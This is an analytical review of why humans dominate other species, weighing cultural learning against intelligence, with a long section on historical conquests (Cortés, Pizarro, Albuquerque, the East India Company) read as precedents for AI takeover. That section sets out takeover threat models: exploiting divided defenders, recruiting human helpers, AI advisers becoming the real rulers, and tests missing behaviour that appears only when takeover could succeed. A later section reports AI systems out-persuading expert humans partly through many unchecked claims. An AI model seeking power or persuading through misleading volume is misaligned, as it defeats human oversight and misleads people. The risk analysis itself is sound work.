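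A rival explanation is that the tools were not worth making in Tasmania's climate. Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is colder but has similar food. The Yahgan and Ona people there hunted with bows, nets and barbed spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. Tierra del Fuego had at least twice as many people as Tasmania, but doubling the population adds only 0.69β in the formula, so regular contact with larger groups to the north probably mattered more. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had very little contact with the mainland. They tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 hunter-gatherer groups.

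Alternatively, a few tools may have disappeared by accident, when the last people who knew how to make them died. Henrich replies that people would probably have reinvented useful tools during the next few thousand years, and that accidental losses would not be concentrated among the most complex ones. In his model, a talented person can reinvent a tool repeatedly, but the group loses it each time because too few learners can copy it well.

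The archaeological record is also disputed. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, which many archaeologists take to mean that people stopped fishing. Everett Bassett suggested that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich thinks his argument holds either way, since mainlanders fished and Tasmanians did not. According to a more recent review cited by Fay and colleagues, Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but later made more complex things, including clothes and canoes, so there was no general decline. If the review is right, Tasmania is a much weaker example of what isolation does. Henrich does not attribute the losses he describes to lower intelligence, since he assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities.

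Other islands provide less detailed examples. The people of the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. By the early twentieth century they had only bamboo craft too flimsy to travel beyond the local islands, although they still had wood suitable for canoes.

### Population and tools on other islands

One island can be exceptional for many reasons, so in 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten societies in Oceania, counting the kinds of tool each used to gather food from the sea around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Across all ten societies, a population ten times as large went with a little under twice as many kinds of tool. There were exceptions, such as Tikopia, which had 22 kinds with 1,500 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 with about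 8,000.

Elsewhere, whether larger populations had more complex tools seems to depend on how people got their food. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard and colleagues (2013) studied 40 societies of farmers and herders. Larger populations had more kinds of tool, and tools with more parts, even after the researchers allowed for the risk of food running out. An earlier study by Collard's group found no such relationship among hunter-gatherers. *Tool use as adaptation* suggests that the risk of going hungry matters more than population size for hunter-gatherers in North America, because specialised tools are worth the effort where a failed hunt could mean starvation.

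Collard and colleagues consider several reasons why the results for Oceania and for hunter-gatherers might conflict. The hunter-gatherer study did not count contact between groups, so it may have underestimated how many people each group learned from. Kline and Boyd studied half as many societies, all from one region. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, which uses a computer model to study such contact, describes the evidence on population size as mixed and possibly stronger for food producers.

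That result is a problem for the cultural account of human dominance, because people lived as hunter-gatherers for most of the species' history and had already spread to every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed. Cause and effect are also hard to separate among farmers. A large population may lead to good technology, but it may also result from it, because better tools feed more people.

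Vaesen and colleagues (2016) reject using Henrich's model, or a related one by Adam Powell and colleagues, to explain prehistory. They argue that the models link population size to culture only under implausible conditions, and that the predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. One questionable condition is that everyone can find and copy the best craftsman in the population. A hunter may know only a few dozen others well. Distant people would then help him much less than the formula implies, because their improvements would reach him through a series of copies, most of which lose something.

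This criticism weakens the idea of a collective brain whose output rises predictably with its size. How well people can find and learn from one another may matter more than how many of them there are. The criticism applies less to the importance of culture. The explorers' deaths, for example, show how much people depend on local knowledge, whether or not bigger populations produce more of it.

### How fast humans spread

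In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (2026), Charles Perreault, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, tried to measure how much faster humans spread than genetic evolution alone would have allowed. He collected range maps for nearly 6,000 land mammal species and grouped the species into genera, families and orders. He then worked out how the area a group occupies rises with its age, its number of species and the variety of its body sizes (Arizona State University, *How humans took over the planet*, 2026).

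He used these relationships to estimate that a typical group of mammals would need about 88 million years and 2,200 separate species to cover as much land as humans do, according to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*. Humans did it as one species in about 300,000 years. Humans worldwide are also less genetically varied than single populations of chimpanzees, so genetic adaptation to each new climate cannot explain most of this spread.

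Perreault also compared the ranges of mammal species with the territories of cultural groups. He concluded that humans are generalists as a species but specialists as groups. Kalahari hunters and Greenland Inuit have the same kind of brain, but they might not survive long in each other's territory. Franklin's men were in much the same position in the Arctic.

The figure of 88 million years is an extrapolation. The grey wolf, the next most widespread mammal, covers half as much land as humans do, so the estimate depends on comparing one species with whole groups of species and on the trend continuing at the extreme end of the data. It also measures the gap between humans and other mammals but does not isolate its cause. Mesoudi, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that culture was probably a key to human success but that the crucial factor could be cooperation, language,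 individual intellect or some combination of them.

The area a species occupies is also an imperfect measure of dominance. Brown rats have reached every continent except Antarctica, but they reached most of them within the last few centuries by travelling on human ships.

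## Historical cases in which a small force took over a large society

Wars between human societies make it easier to separate the effects of intelligence and culture than comparisons between species do. In the sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards helped bring down the two largest empires in the Americas, and there is no good reason to think they were more intelligent than the people they defeated.

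Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, used these conquests in 2020 to argue against a common assumption about AI takeover. In the discussion of AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he describes the assumption that an actor needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. It would then have to start out very powerful, as a major state does, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. He attributes this view to Grace and Christiano. A related argument is that China can do far more than any one person but still can't take over the world, so an AI system would have to be vastly more capable than a person. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky accepts the high standard Kokotajlo describes and argues that AI could meet it.

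A divided parliament shows how the assumption could fail. If two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two, the third party can give either of the others a majority and may get a lot in return. The winning coalition needs a majority, but no member had one at the start. Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest in similar terms. A conqueror persuades people to obey, partly by becoming the ruler everyone expects everyone else to obey, and each victory brings allies for the next fight.

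The table gives rough figures for four decisive battles. Many come from participants, who had reason to exaggerate.

| Battle | Force from Europe | Fighting alongside it | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malacca, 1511 | about 1,500 | about 800 Chinese and Indian auxiliaries | about 20,000 |
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | about 1,000 | 75,000 to 200,000 native warriors | 80,000 to 300,000 |
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 | hardly anyone | several thousand attendants, with tens of thousands of soldiers nearby |
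| Plassey, 1757 | about 1,000 | 2,100 Indian soldiers | about 50,000, many of whom did not fight |

### Cortés in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had millions of people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés won over towns that resented Aztec rule, entered the capital as a guest and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. While he was away, his men massacred nobles at a festival in the capital, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died in the fighting, and the Spaniards escaped in mid-1520 with heavy losses.

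They recovered in Tlaxcala, a state that had long fought the Aztecs. In May 1521 Cortés attacked the capital again with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons and 13 boats built for the lake. He also had at least 75,000 native warriors, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, so Spaniards made up little more than 1% of the army that took the city.

For this reason, many historians object to the way Kokotajlo frames the story. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books on the conquests and calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires. One of the books, by Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among the peoples of the region. Matthew Restall, who wrote *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), now regrets using the phrase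 "native allies", because local leaders often started the alliances.

Cortés seriously misjudged almost everyone he met, according to HistoryNet, though Kokotajlo credits the conquistadors with "strategic and diplomatic cunning". He mistook an army of mostly Maya conscripts for professionals, underestimated the Aztecs because their emperor had ordered them not to fight, and overestimated his first allies, the Totonacs. When he sent horsemen to capture a few Tlaxcalans, the Tlaxcalans fought back and killed two horses. His later alliance with Tlaxcala owed at least as much to Tlaxcalan plans as to his own.

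Weapons mattered too, though guns mattered less than legend suggests, according to a passage by Restall quoted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012). Cannons were scarce and hard to move without roads, and gunpowder got damp. A soldier with a harquebus, an early long gun, was lucky to fire it once before using it as a club. The steel sword was much more useful because it was longer and less brittle than the Aztecs' obsidian blades. The Aztecs also often tried to take captives, while the Spaniards fought to kill, according to SuperSummary's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*.

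Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards' technology was better, "but not that much better". A commenter on his post quotes the military historian Bret Devereaux, who says that the military technology of armies in the Americas was thousands of years behind that of Europe and Asia. Devereaux thinks that steel, horses, disciplined formations or disease could each have given the invaders an overwhelming advantage. Kokotajlo replies that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and that the Aztecs several times came close to wiping them out. Restall's account fits both observations. Steel let a small party survive long enough for its allies to rescue it, but the party could not have taken the city without those allies.

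### How much disease explains

Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan after the Spaniards had fled, and killed perhaps 40% of its people before the final siege. The Aztecs had no immunity, while most of the Spaniards had some. In the discussion of the AI Impacts post, Matthew Barnett argued that disease was the main cause of the conquests, and that the lesson for AI is therefore about pandemics.

Kokotajlo replied that epidemics leave most of the puzzle unexplained. If an epidemic kills 90% of a society that outnumbers its invaders by 10,000 to one, the survivors still outnumber the invaders by 1,000 to one. Barnett answered that besides reducing numbers, an epidemic removes commanders, leaves fields untended and disables many survivors, so a society that has lost 90% of its people may have lost nearly all its ability to act together.

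The order of events supports Kokotajlo on some points. Cortés took the emperor hostage and made his first alliances before smallpox arrived, and the disease then killed his allies as well as his enemies, as Kokotajlo noted after further reading. Kokotajlo had added a caveat to his post that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three histories. Restall disagrees. He thinks the conquest depended on disease, native disunity and steel together, and that expeditions like those of Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing.

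Disease may also help explain how the Spaniards came to dominate the region after the victory. The Tlaxcalans and other allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards in 1521 and could perhaps have turned on them, but it was the Spaniards who broke their treaties. Further epidemics weakened every native state, while ships kept bringing more Spaniards.

### Pizarro in Peru

Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years earlier, and two of his other sons had then fought a civil war. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro in the town of Cajamarca and came with thousands of mostly unarmed attendants. The Spaniards ambushed them and captured him. His army did not attack, perhaps because it feared for his life. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months, had him killed in 1533,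 and marched on the capital, Cuzco, with help from Atahualpa's Inca rivals.

In the conquest of the Incas, deceit mattered more than alliances, at least at first. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards killed the emperor's attendants with a volley of gunfire, but Restall says Europeans had not yet developed volley fire. Swords, horses and surprise are a more likely explanation. The Incas found horses especially hard to deal with because they had no experience of stopping a cavalry charge.

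The Incas did learn from fighting the Spaniards, though. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, escaped and rebelled. His forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged Cuzco but failed to retake it. Dyck mentions evidence that Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. But thousands of warriors from the Cañari, a people the Incas had conquered, fought for the Spaniards. Pizarro had captured the emperor in an afternoon, but full control took 40 years because the last independent Inca state held out until 1572.

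Taking the ruler hostage was standard practice for the Spaniards, so it looks less like individual brilliance. Even before Cortés reached Mexico, they were capturing local leaders to ransom them, rule through them or kill them. Pizarro could use a method that others had tested, while the Incas had apparently heard nothing about Mexico.

### Afonso in the Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque conquered much less territory, but his opponents had better weapons. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing strategic ports. Portugal had about 1.5 million people, and Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. He captured Goa, in western India, in 1510, lost it, and recaptured it that November. The next year he took Malacca, in what is now Malaysia.

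Contrary to Kokotajlo's account, Afonso had not completed the plan by 1513. His attack on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed that year. He attacked Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1507 but failed to keep it, and secured it only in 1515.

Neither an epidemic nor an overwhelming lead in weapons explains Afonso's victories. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, call the contests in Mexico and Peru deeply unequal, but point out that people in Asia fought with firearms and steel swords. They add that 168 men could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire, which ruled much of India. The Portuguese did have sailing ships with heavy guns and, later, fortresses designed to withstand artillery. Ships also made it much easier to supply a distant fort. By one estimate quoted in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, a premodern ship could carry as much cargo as about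 4,000 horses could.

The political scientist Jason Sharman thinks even this gives European arms too much credit. *Myths of military revolution* argues that the innovations that transformed war in Europe were largely absent from expeditions overseas, and that Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states. According to the London Review Bookshop's page on his book *Empires of the Weak*, they won control of the sea mostly by default, because the great Asian powers cared about land. This account may understate the importance of the ships' guns, but it helps explain why the Portuguese could hold ports without provoking the full strength of the inland empires.

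Local help was also essential. *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia* (Scammell, 1980) attributes European success very largely to exploiting local conflicts and securing local aid. At Goa, Afonso recruited mercenaries, war elephants, dancing girls and musicians. Timoji, a local privateer, had joined the first attack with about 2,000 men.

Kokotajlo uses Afonso to show that a small force can win without disease or a large technological lead, and Cortés and Pizarro to show how much a small force can win. No single case shows both, because Cortés and Pizarro had far better weapons than their opponents and benefited from epidemics, while Afonso, who had neither advantage, conquered ports rather than empires. Barnett made much the same objection. Kokotajlo replied that Malacca was a state in its own right, with many more people than Afonso had soldiers. That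 is true, but Malacca was still much smaller than the empires Cortés and Pizarro conquered.

### The East India Company in Bengal

The English East India Company comes closer to combining the two. It had traded in India for about 150 years when it helped overthrow Siraj ud-Daula, the ruler of Bengal, in 1757. Bengalis helped plan the overthrow. In a passage from *The Anarchy* quoted in Far Outliers' *Bengalis Recruit the East India Company, 1757* (2020), William Dalrymple describes how bankers and merchants who feared for their income joined disaffected officers and sought to bring in the Company's soldiers. He adds that this was not part of any imperial master plan.

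Robert Clive led about 3,100 men, two thirds of them Indian, against an army of roughly 50,000 at Plassey. Conspirators commanded much of that army and kept their troops out of the battle. The East India Company lost fewer than 30 men, and one of the conspirators, Mir Jafar, became ruler of Bengal with its support.

After the Company won another victory in 1764, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa (Dalrymple, 2015, *The East India Company*). The Company could now pay Indian soldiers with Indian taxes and use them to win more territory to tax. It also borrowed heavily from Indian bankers, and *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj* (Dalrymple, 2019) treats their credit as one of the foundations of its empire. A century after its founding, the Company's head office had only 35 permanent employees (Open, *The First Predator*), and by the early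 nineteenth century it had an army of 250,000 (Dublin Review of Books, *A Licence to Print Money*).

The Company's weapons were better than those of its Indian opponents in some respects, but its organisation and finances probably mattered more. It could borrow, pay its troops regularly and keep operating when a commander died. The Mughal Empire was also breaking up, so the Company could deal with the provinces one at a time. Even so, the Company took about half a century to replace the Mughals as the main power in India.

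The East India Company is an awkward case for Grace's argument that people generally keep powerful corporations under control. Its employees had ordinary human abilities, yet it took over a large part of the subcontinent. Courts and Parliament in London could restrain it, but they were months away by sea and often profited from its success. The British government took full control only after the Indian rebellion of 1857. People in Bengal had even less control over the Company once it collected their taxes and commanded the strongest army in the region.

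### Expeditions that failed

Anyone who studies only successful conquerors will overestimate how easy conquest is. Kokotajlo responds to this objection that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes", but Restall says failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. Francisco de Montejo's early attempts to conquer Yucatan failed, as did early campaigns in the mountains of northern Oaxaca. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought beside Cortés in Mexico, led an expedition towards the northern Inca empire. Many of his men, including Indigenous people he had forced to come, died in the Andean snow. When the survivors arrived, another Spaniard had already claimed the area.

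Europeans also failed closer to home, in North Africa, where Portugal and the Habsburg rulers of Spain spent huge sums and many lives with little lasting success, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*. They sent much larger armies there than Cortés or Pizarro led, so neither the size of the force nor the skill of European soldiers can have been decisive.

Kokotajlo has a good reply to the idea that the winners were merely lucky. People from one small region had three spectacular successes within about 30 years, which suggests a common cause. The failures show that this cause was often not enough. They are consistent with his conclusion that such takeovers are "occasionally possible", but we can't tell from these cases how likely a given attempt is to succeed.

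Even a low success rate is dangerous for defenders if attackers can keep trying. If ten independent expeditions each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. Spain could lose a few hundred men and send more, so the Aztecs had to defeat every expedition to keep their capital. Whether AI systems would get repeated chances depends on how people responded to the first failure.

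### Knowledge without greater intelligence

The conquerors were no more intelligent than the conquered, so these cases are evidence against the view that raw brainpower causes lopsided victories. The invaders had inherited most of their advantages. Gunpowder came from China, horses from the Eurasian steppe and steel from many generations of smiths. Europe, Asia and North Africa had exchanged inventions for millennia, while the Americas had been largely cut off from them. This is roughly what we would expect if human power came from a collective brain, and it fits well with the account of human power that Grace and Levy give.

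To separate the effect of equipment from that of know-how, Kokotajlo asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his weapons, trained them thoroughly and left. He doubts it, although they would have known the country much better than the Spaniards did. The Spaniards also had experience of earlier conquests in the Caribbean and the Canary Islands, and ships that connected them to a supply of recruits. Without the experiment, nobody can say how much each advantage contributed. The local warriors also might not have wanted an empire.

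Kokotajlo uses Japan as an example of what happens when defenders have the relevant knowledge. When the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with warships in 1853 to force the country to open its ports, the Japanese government had already heard about the expedition from the Dutch. Its leaders kept their distance from the visitors, and Japan later modernised without being conquered. Kokotajlo admits that greater unity in Japan, or less greed among the Americans, may have mattered more than information.

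The cases therefore support the view that a modest lead in knowledge and coordination can be enough to take over a large society when the defenders are divided. They provide much less evidence about what a large lead in intelligence would do, because no army in them had one. Kokotajlo guesses that greater intelligence could give an AI system the benefits that experience gave the conquistadors. It might for some purposes, such as spotting a weakness in an opponent's plan. But Cortés learned which towns hated the Aztecs by asking people and making mistakes. Even a brilliant stranger would have had trouble deducing that, or how an Inca army would behave when its emperor was a prisoner.

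### How an AI system would differ from a conquistador

An AI system would start with much more information than Cortés had. Its training text includes histories of these conquests and detailed descriptions of the societies it would face. People would also know far more about the system than the Aztecs knew about Spain. Developers can test it thousands of times and read its records, although tests may miss behaviour that appears only when a takeover attempt has a real chance of success.

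An AI system would be in a weaker physical position than the conquistadors, who could eat local food, sleep in local houses and defend themselves with swords. It needs electricity, chips and repairs, which people control, so it would depend on human helpers for longer than the Spaniards depended on Tlaxcala. But if it had many copies, it could lose some of them and still keep the information they held.

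An AI might not find those helpers hard to recruit. The Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat the Aztecs, and the Bengali bankers wanted to protect their income. Neither group meant to give a foreign power control of the country. Kokotajlo imagines a similar conflict in which some humans with AI advisers fight other humans, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers the related danger that a small group of people uses AI to seize power for itself.

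Conquistadors were also recognisable as possible rulers. They could marry into noble families, hold office and make treaties, and they claimed to speak for a distant king who might send more ships. An AI system would need human intermediaries for most of this. But a government or company that had come to rely on it might hesitate to switch it off.

Finally, taking over one society is easier than taking over the world. Cortés defeated the Aztecs but remained a subject of the Spanish crown, which soon reduced his authority, and the Portuguese king replaced Afonso as governor in 1515. Both men still depended on people in Europe after their conquests. An AI system that gained control of one country would still face the others. Unlike the Incas, those countries would have had a warning, and many would have armies and capable AI systems of their own.

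## Whether greater ability brings power: people compared with people and with AI

Neither side in the sixteenth-century conquests was more intelligent than the other. But individual people differ in intelligence, so we can check whether more intelligent people end up richer or in charge. Researchers have also begun to test people against AI systems at predicting events and persuading others, two skills that should help anyone who wants power.

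Grace doubts that intelligence reliably outweighs money, allies and social standing. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130, roughly the top 2%, earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, or $200 to $617 per IQ point. The extra income is useful but too small to let anyone dominate other people. Her figures match those of the economist Jay Zagorsky, who in 2007 analysed a survey of about 7,400 Americans. He found no clear link between IQ and wealth once he allowed for other differences between people.

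Grace also observes that many people who become very successful through their intelligence do so by displaying it, as writers and comedians do. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, less often become rich and famous. She concedes that this may only reflect which professions give most of the rewards to a few stars.

### Politicians and chief executives in Sweden

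Sweden used to test almost every young man for military service at about 18. Conscripts took a written test of reasoning, and psychologists interviewed them to judge their maturity, energy and emotional stability. Conscripts had a reason to try hard, because better results led to better postings. Economists have since matched the scores to records of what the men did later.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses records of more than 200,000 candidates for local and national office, about 50,000 of whom won seats. For the men born between 1951 and 1980, it also uses two test scores, each on a scale from 1 to 9.

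| Group | Average reasoning score | Average leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Council candidates who lost | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Councillors | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 6.8 |

The average member of parliament scored 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in reasoning, equivalent to an IQ of about 113 and higher than about 80% of men. Grace describes elected representatives as only slightly smarter than average, which fits the councillors but understates the gap for members of parliament. Politicians outscored their own brothers by 70% as much as they outscored men in general, so family privilege doesn't explain most of the gap.

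If the scores of members of the Swedish parliament are spread as widely as other men's, a man with an IQ of 130 is about five times as likely as an average man to become a member. But parliament has only 349 seats, so he will almost certainly never hold one. Doctors averaged 7.4, much higher than members of parliament.

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) is a similar study of 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company, one with assets above roughly $1.3 billion, scored higher than 83% of men in reasoning and 92% in the psychologists' interview, and was taller than 74%. In predicting who became a chief executive, the interview accounted for about 58% of the combined weight of the three measures, reasoning for 31% and height for 12%. An extra centimetre of height counted about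 as much as one extra IQ point.

Large-company chief executives were further above average in pay than in ability. The median one was in the top 5% for the three traits combined but in the top 0.1% for income, and the traits explained only about a tenth of his pay advantage. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than he did. Many of them had chosen medicine or engineering, but Adams and colleagues found that those working in lower-level management still outnumbered large-company chief executives by over 100 to one.

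Ability therefore improves a person's chances of reaching a powerful position, but most able people never reach one.

In the Swedish data, the top score of 9 covers the best 4% of men, so it doesn't distinguish someone who is one in 25 from someone who is one in a million. This matters for AI because, if extreme ability brought disproportionate power, these studies could easily miss it.

### How wide the human range is

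People may also be too similar in intelligence for studies of them to show how much it can do. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores most, because nearly all of them are tall. If human minds span only a small part of the possible range, intelligence could explain little of the difference in power between people but nearly all of the difference between a person and a much more intelligent machine.

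The relationship between IQ and income among people might be a poor guide to machines. If each IQ point added $200 to $617 a year, a mind with an IQ of 1,000 would earn about $180,000 to $555,000 a year more than average, roughly a surgeon's salary. But nobody knows what an IQ of 1,000 would mean, since the scale only ranks people against one another.

Grace replies that people are not nearly identical, and uses chess to show it. Elo ratings predict chess results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and one rated 2,000 points higher should score about 100,000 times as much. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points. She puts the gap between amateur play and random moves at somewhere between 400 and 2,800, based on guesses from an online forum. On these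 estimates, the range of human skill is comparable in size to the range below it. Computers also took decades to cross the human range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s and world-champion level in 1997.

The gap in skill between chess grandmasters and the weakest players is good evidence that people differ widely in what they can do. It is weaker evidence that they differ widely in intelligence, because a grandmaster has usually studied chess for many years, while the weakest players have hardly studied at all.

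### Whether clever people make clever groups

Powerful people mostly act through organisations, so how much individual intelligence matters could depend on what makes groups succeed. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and sharing out limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor, which Woolley's team called collective intelligence, explained about 43% of the variation in scores.

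The average IQ of a group's members explained only about 2% of the differences in this factor. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, though this skill explained only about 7% of the differences. Groups did worse if a few people did most of the talking.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got a very different result in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, members' IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and neither equal turn-taking nor the number of women helped. That same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from earlier studies and questioned whether groups have a general ability. Woolley and colleagues responded in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general ability, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

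The 2021 analysis is much larger than the studies that contradict it, but its authors include the people who proposed the idea. These experiments also involve strangers working together for about an hour, so they provide little evidence about an organisation that can choose and train its members and dismiss those who don't cooperate.

### Forecasting contests

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explained that extra calculation soon stops helping in forecasting, unlike in chess. A trained team with good data can get close to the *irreducible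 error*, the uncertainty that no forecaster could remove.

AI forecasters have improved quickly since then. Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events, runs a regular tournament for people and bots called the Metaculus Cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville reported that on 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, ahead of the best human with 621, and that AI systems held half of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. When the Cup ended in September, AI systems took the first two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026), the first time an AI system had won.

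Typical bots are weaker than the winners. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd in a field of 1,130 people in the spring Cup. It also came 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is less impressive. The Cup is an imperfect test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because anyone can enter and people compete individually. Many bots enter, so one may win partly by luck.

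A separate Metaculus contest comes closer to what they had in mind. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, gives the latest scores. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Period | Bot team's score against professionals |
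|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to tell who was better. If the teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time. The contest could still have missed a modest difference in skill. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, evidently because the weaker members lowered the average.

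In July, the Forecasting Research Institute also reported a likely tie between AI systems and elite human "superforecasters", in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In October 2025 the superforecasters had still been ahead, with an average squared error of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. But some of the institute's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price before they answer. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten that price. On those questions, the two sides may have tied partly because neither could improve much on the market price.

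Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction, about forecasting, has held so far. AI systems have caught up with teams of trained people but have not meaningfully outperformed them, and many of the questions are not geopolitical. For instance, Metaculus has asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. *AI is not normal technology* describes their predictions on forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. The forecasting prediction has not been falsified yet, but it plausibly will be soon, because the bots' deficit fell from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year.

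The next few seasons should help show whether professionals are already close to the irreducible error. If they are, the bots' scores should level off near zero. If the bots pull clearly ahead, the professionals had more room for improvement than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. The current scores can't settle this, because they only compare forecasters with one another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise.

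### Persuasion in open conversation

AI systems have overtaken people in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, without knowing which it was, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

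| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. No human persuader was clearly better than the AI average.

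Speed and volume seem to explain most of the difference. The AI systems wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at noticing which were false.

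This fits the exception Narayanan and Kapoor make for tasks where speed is decisive, but suggests the exception is broader than they expected. They would probably object that the debaters had no AI tools. The experimenters disabled copying and pasting, so no one could use text an AI had written. A debater allowed to use such text might have matched the machine, though perhaps mainly by passing on AI-written messages.

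The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting 2,888 people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI system or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, even though the fundraisers' firm had collected money for the same charity for seven years.

None of this tests whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interest. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and someone who gives 21 pence to a children's charity may be glad to have done so. A real test would mean trying to persuade people to sign a bad contract or hand over their savings, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve that. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, although the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by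 then. When people got a new chance to donate after about four and a half months, those who had talked to the AI gave no more than those who had talked to a fundraiser.

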